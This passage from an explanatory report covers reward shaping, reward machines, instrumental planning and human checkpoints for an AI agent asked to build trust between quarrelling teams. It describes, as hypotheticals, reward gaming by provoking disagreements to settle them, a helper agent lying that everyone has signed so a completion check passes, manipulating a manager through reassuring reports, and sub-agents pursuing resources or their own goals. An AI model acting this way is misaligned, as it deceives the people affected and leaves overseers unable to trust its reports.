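Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If all runs have the same start and final states, they receive the same total bonus, so the behaviour that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. When γ is below 1, the total is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and its first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

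In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right add three points for each move right and subtract three for each move left. Going right and then back now loses two points, the same as without any bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus that doesn't have this form may lead the agent to learn worse behaviour.

In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They set the potential to −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is the estimated number of steps the task takes. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10 points.

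The ideal potential is the most reward the agent can still expect to earn from each state. It would make learning easy, but calculating it amounts to solving the task, as with a perfect process verifier. A poor potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged but may not help the agent find it. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary ones, although they were easier to tune.

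If the company rewards its agent for every disagreement it settles, the agent could earn more by provoking small disagreements and then settling them. If the potential is instead minus the number of open disagreements, each new disagreement subtracts as much reward as settling it adds. The theorem assumes that a reward for the real goal already exists. It shows that such bonuses won't distort whatever final score the company adopts for trust, but it can't be used to choose that score.

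### Task stages as a machine

A reward machine also prevents an agent from being rewarded twice for the same milestone. It is a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of stages and rules for moving between them. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. The automaton starts in a "no coffee" stage, moves to "has coffee" when the agent visits the coffee machine, and gives one point if the agent then reaches the office. The agent's position alone doesn't show whether it already has coffee, so the automaton keeps track of that. A second visit to the coffee machine doesn't change the stage, so the agent gets no reward for it.

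For the trust task, the stages might be "talks held", "account agreed" and "promises kept", with a separate failure stage if someone resigns. Each event needs a detector. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumes that these detectors work perfectly, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which an agent can't be sure whether it has completed a step. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it gives a certain spot a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding gold, its belief that it has found some after k digs is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 51% after two digs and 92% after seven. But the chance should stay at 30%, because digging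 again doesn't change whether the spot contains gold. A robot trained with this method learned to dig in the same place repeatedly.

A simulated cleaning agent made the same error about a kitchen it had not yet seen. At every moment it assigned a small chance that each chore was already done, and these chances accumulated. It often stayed in the foyer, increasingly confident that the kitchen was clean.

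A simpler method, which treated the most likely reading as certain, also failed. The mining robot often dug at a nearby spot that it had estimated had a 60% chance of containing gold, found pyrite, and took it straight to the depot.

The best method predicted the current stage from the whole history instead of adding up separate guesses. With this method, the robot dug in several different places. The method did almost as well as an agent with perfect detectors in all four test environments. In the more complex environments, it learned to predict the stage from examples labelled with the true stage.

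If the agent also has to learn the automaton, wrong detections can lead it to learn the wrong stages. Parac and colleagues developed a method that gives less weight to uncertain observations when it infers the stages. It performed about as well as systems with automata written by hand.

An agent working on trust could easily repeat the mining robot's mistake. If it asks a cautious manager every week whether things are better and always hears "perhaps", it learns little from the seventh answer that it didn't learn from the first. It would learn more by asking seven different people, provided they haven't been repeating each other's opinions. Li and colleagues' best method would be hard to apply because no one has a large set of past quarrels labelled with the true level of trust at each moment.

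### Steps that help whatever comes next

When no one can tell which route leads to the goal, an agent can still look for steps that would help on many routes, such as gathering information, saving money and keeping options open. P₂B, short for "Plan to P₂B Better", generalises this idea into the maxim that a planner should bring about more or better planning towards its goal. A person who glances up from a phone while walking through a building follows this maxim, because seeing where the door is helps them plan their way to it.

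Proponents of P₂B argue that familiar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities, are special cases of it. A planner that can't reach its goal directly leaves the problem to another planner, usually its future self, and tries to put that planner in a better position to solve it.

Critics question whether planning is the more basic idea, since one could equally say that better planning serves the acquisition of resources by letting an agent use resources it couldn't use before. They also object that an agent that looks up the best action for every situation in a complete table can't improve its planning, yet may still seek resources and try to stay in operation. Proponents reply that they count any system that behaves like a planner as a planner. This answers the objection but makes the claim close to true by definition, which they partly concede. They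 defend P₂B as a useful way to think about agents, and neither side offers experimental evidence.

Many of the steps P₂B recommends are easy to check, whether or not it unifies all instrumental goals. Suppose the quarrel has one of three equally likely causes: the workload, one of the managers or an old insult. The right remedy works 60% of the time and the wrong ones never work, so an agent that picks a remedy at random succeeds 20% of the time. If private talks would reveal the cause in 80% of cases, holding them first raises this to at least 48%. A checker can confirm from the agent's records that it held the talks, and they would be useful whatever the cause. Replacing a manager could help only if that manager were the cause, and it might be impossible to reverse.

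The maxim takes the goal as given, as one critic noted, but the company doesn't yet know exactly what it means by trust. An agent following it could also keep preparing forever. The proponents respond that a planner should act directly whenever an obvious action leads to the goal, but few actions in the trust task obviously do. Zhao and colleagues' video editor shows that endless preparation is a real danger.

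### Asking a person at set points

The company can also have the agent stop at certain points and ask someone. This is useful only if the person can judge what the agent asks about. The table lists some possible questions for the trust task.

| When to ask | Whom | What they can judge | What they can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The managers | Which meaning of "trust" they accept | Whether the plan will achieve it |
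| After the private talks | Each member | Whether the agent's notes reflect what they said | Whether the other team was sincere |
| Before moving someone to another team | A senior manager | Whether the company accepts the cost | What would have happened otherwise |
| Three months later | Members of both teams | Whether they now rely on each other | Which step made the difference |

Most of these questions are about the person's own views or decisions, on which they have special knowledge or authority. None requires predicting whether a step will lead to trust.

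Asking people to approve every step would take a lot of their time and create many chances for a good step to fail review. At the 68% approval rate from METR's study of code review, a plan that needs four independent approvals would get them all at the first review about 21% of the time, while one that needs 20 would almost never do so. It therefore makes sense to ask only about irreversible steps and changes to the criteria.

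The medical studies suggest that people can also contribute a lot before the work starts, by writing criteria or supplying reference answers. For the trust task, managers could describe a past quarrel that ended well and explain how they knew.

A person's approval can also become a target. Demski and Garrabrant describe the human manipulation problem, in which an agent that tries to satisfy people finds it easier to change what they want. Their example is a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. In a milder version, an agent would send the senior manager such reassuring reports that she stops expecting the teams to work together without supervision.

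### When a part of the agent pursues only its subgoal

Even with good criteria, dividing a goal into subgoals is risky because an agent may give a subgoal to a helper agent, or to a part of itself, that has no reason to care about anything else. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses and creates a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. They also imagine an agent that wants to save the world and assigns a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world.

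Suppose the trust agent asks a helper to get every member's signature on a joint statement. The helper could tell each person that everyone else has already signed. The completion check would pass, but the teams would trust each other less once they discovered the lie. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to do a task rather than just convince the rest of the system that the task is done.

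Giving the helper the whole goal would reduce this risk, but then the helper would have to solve the whole problem, so dividing the work would save little. The agent could instead add "always" conditions, such as "tell no one anything false", but it would have to foresee which conditions the helper needs.

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable when people design every part, or when an agent deliberately sets each subgoal. They expect more trouble when a system finds solutions by searching through many possibilities, as machine learning does. The search may produce something that pursues its own goal, which matched the intended goal only in the cases the search tested. Zhao and colleagues' video editor may be a mild example, since no one designed it to inspect footage for its own sake.
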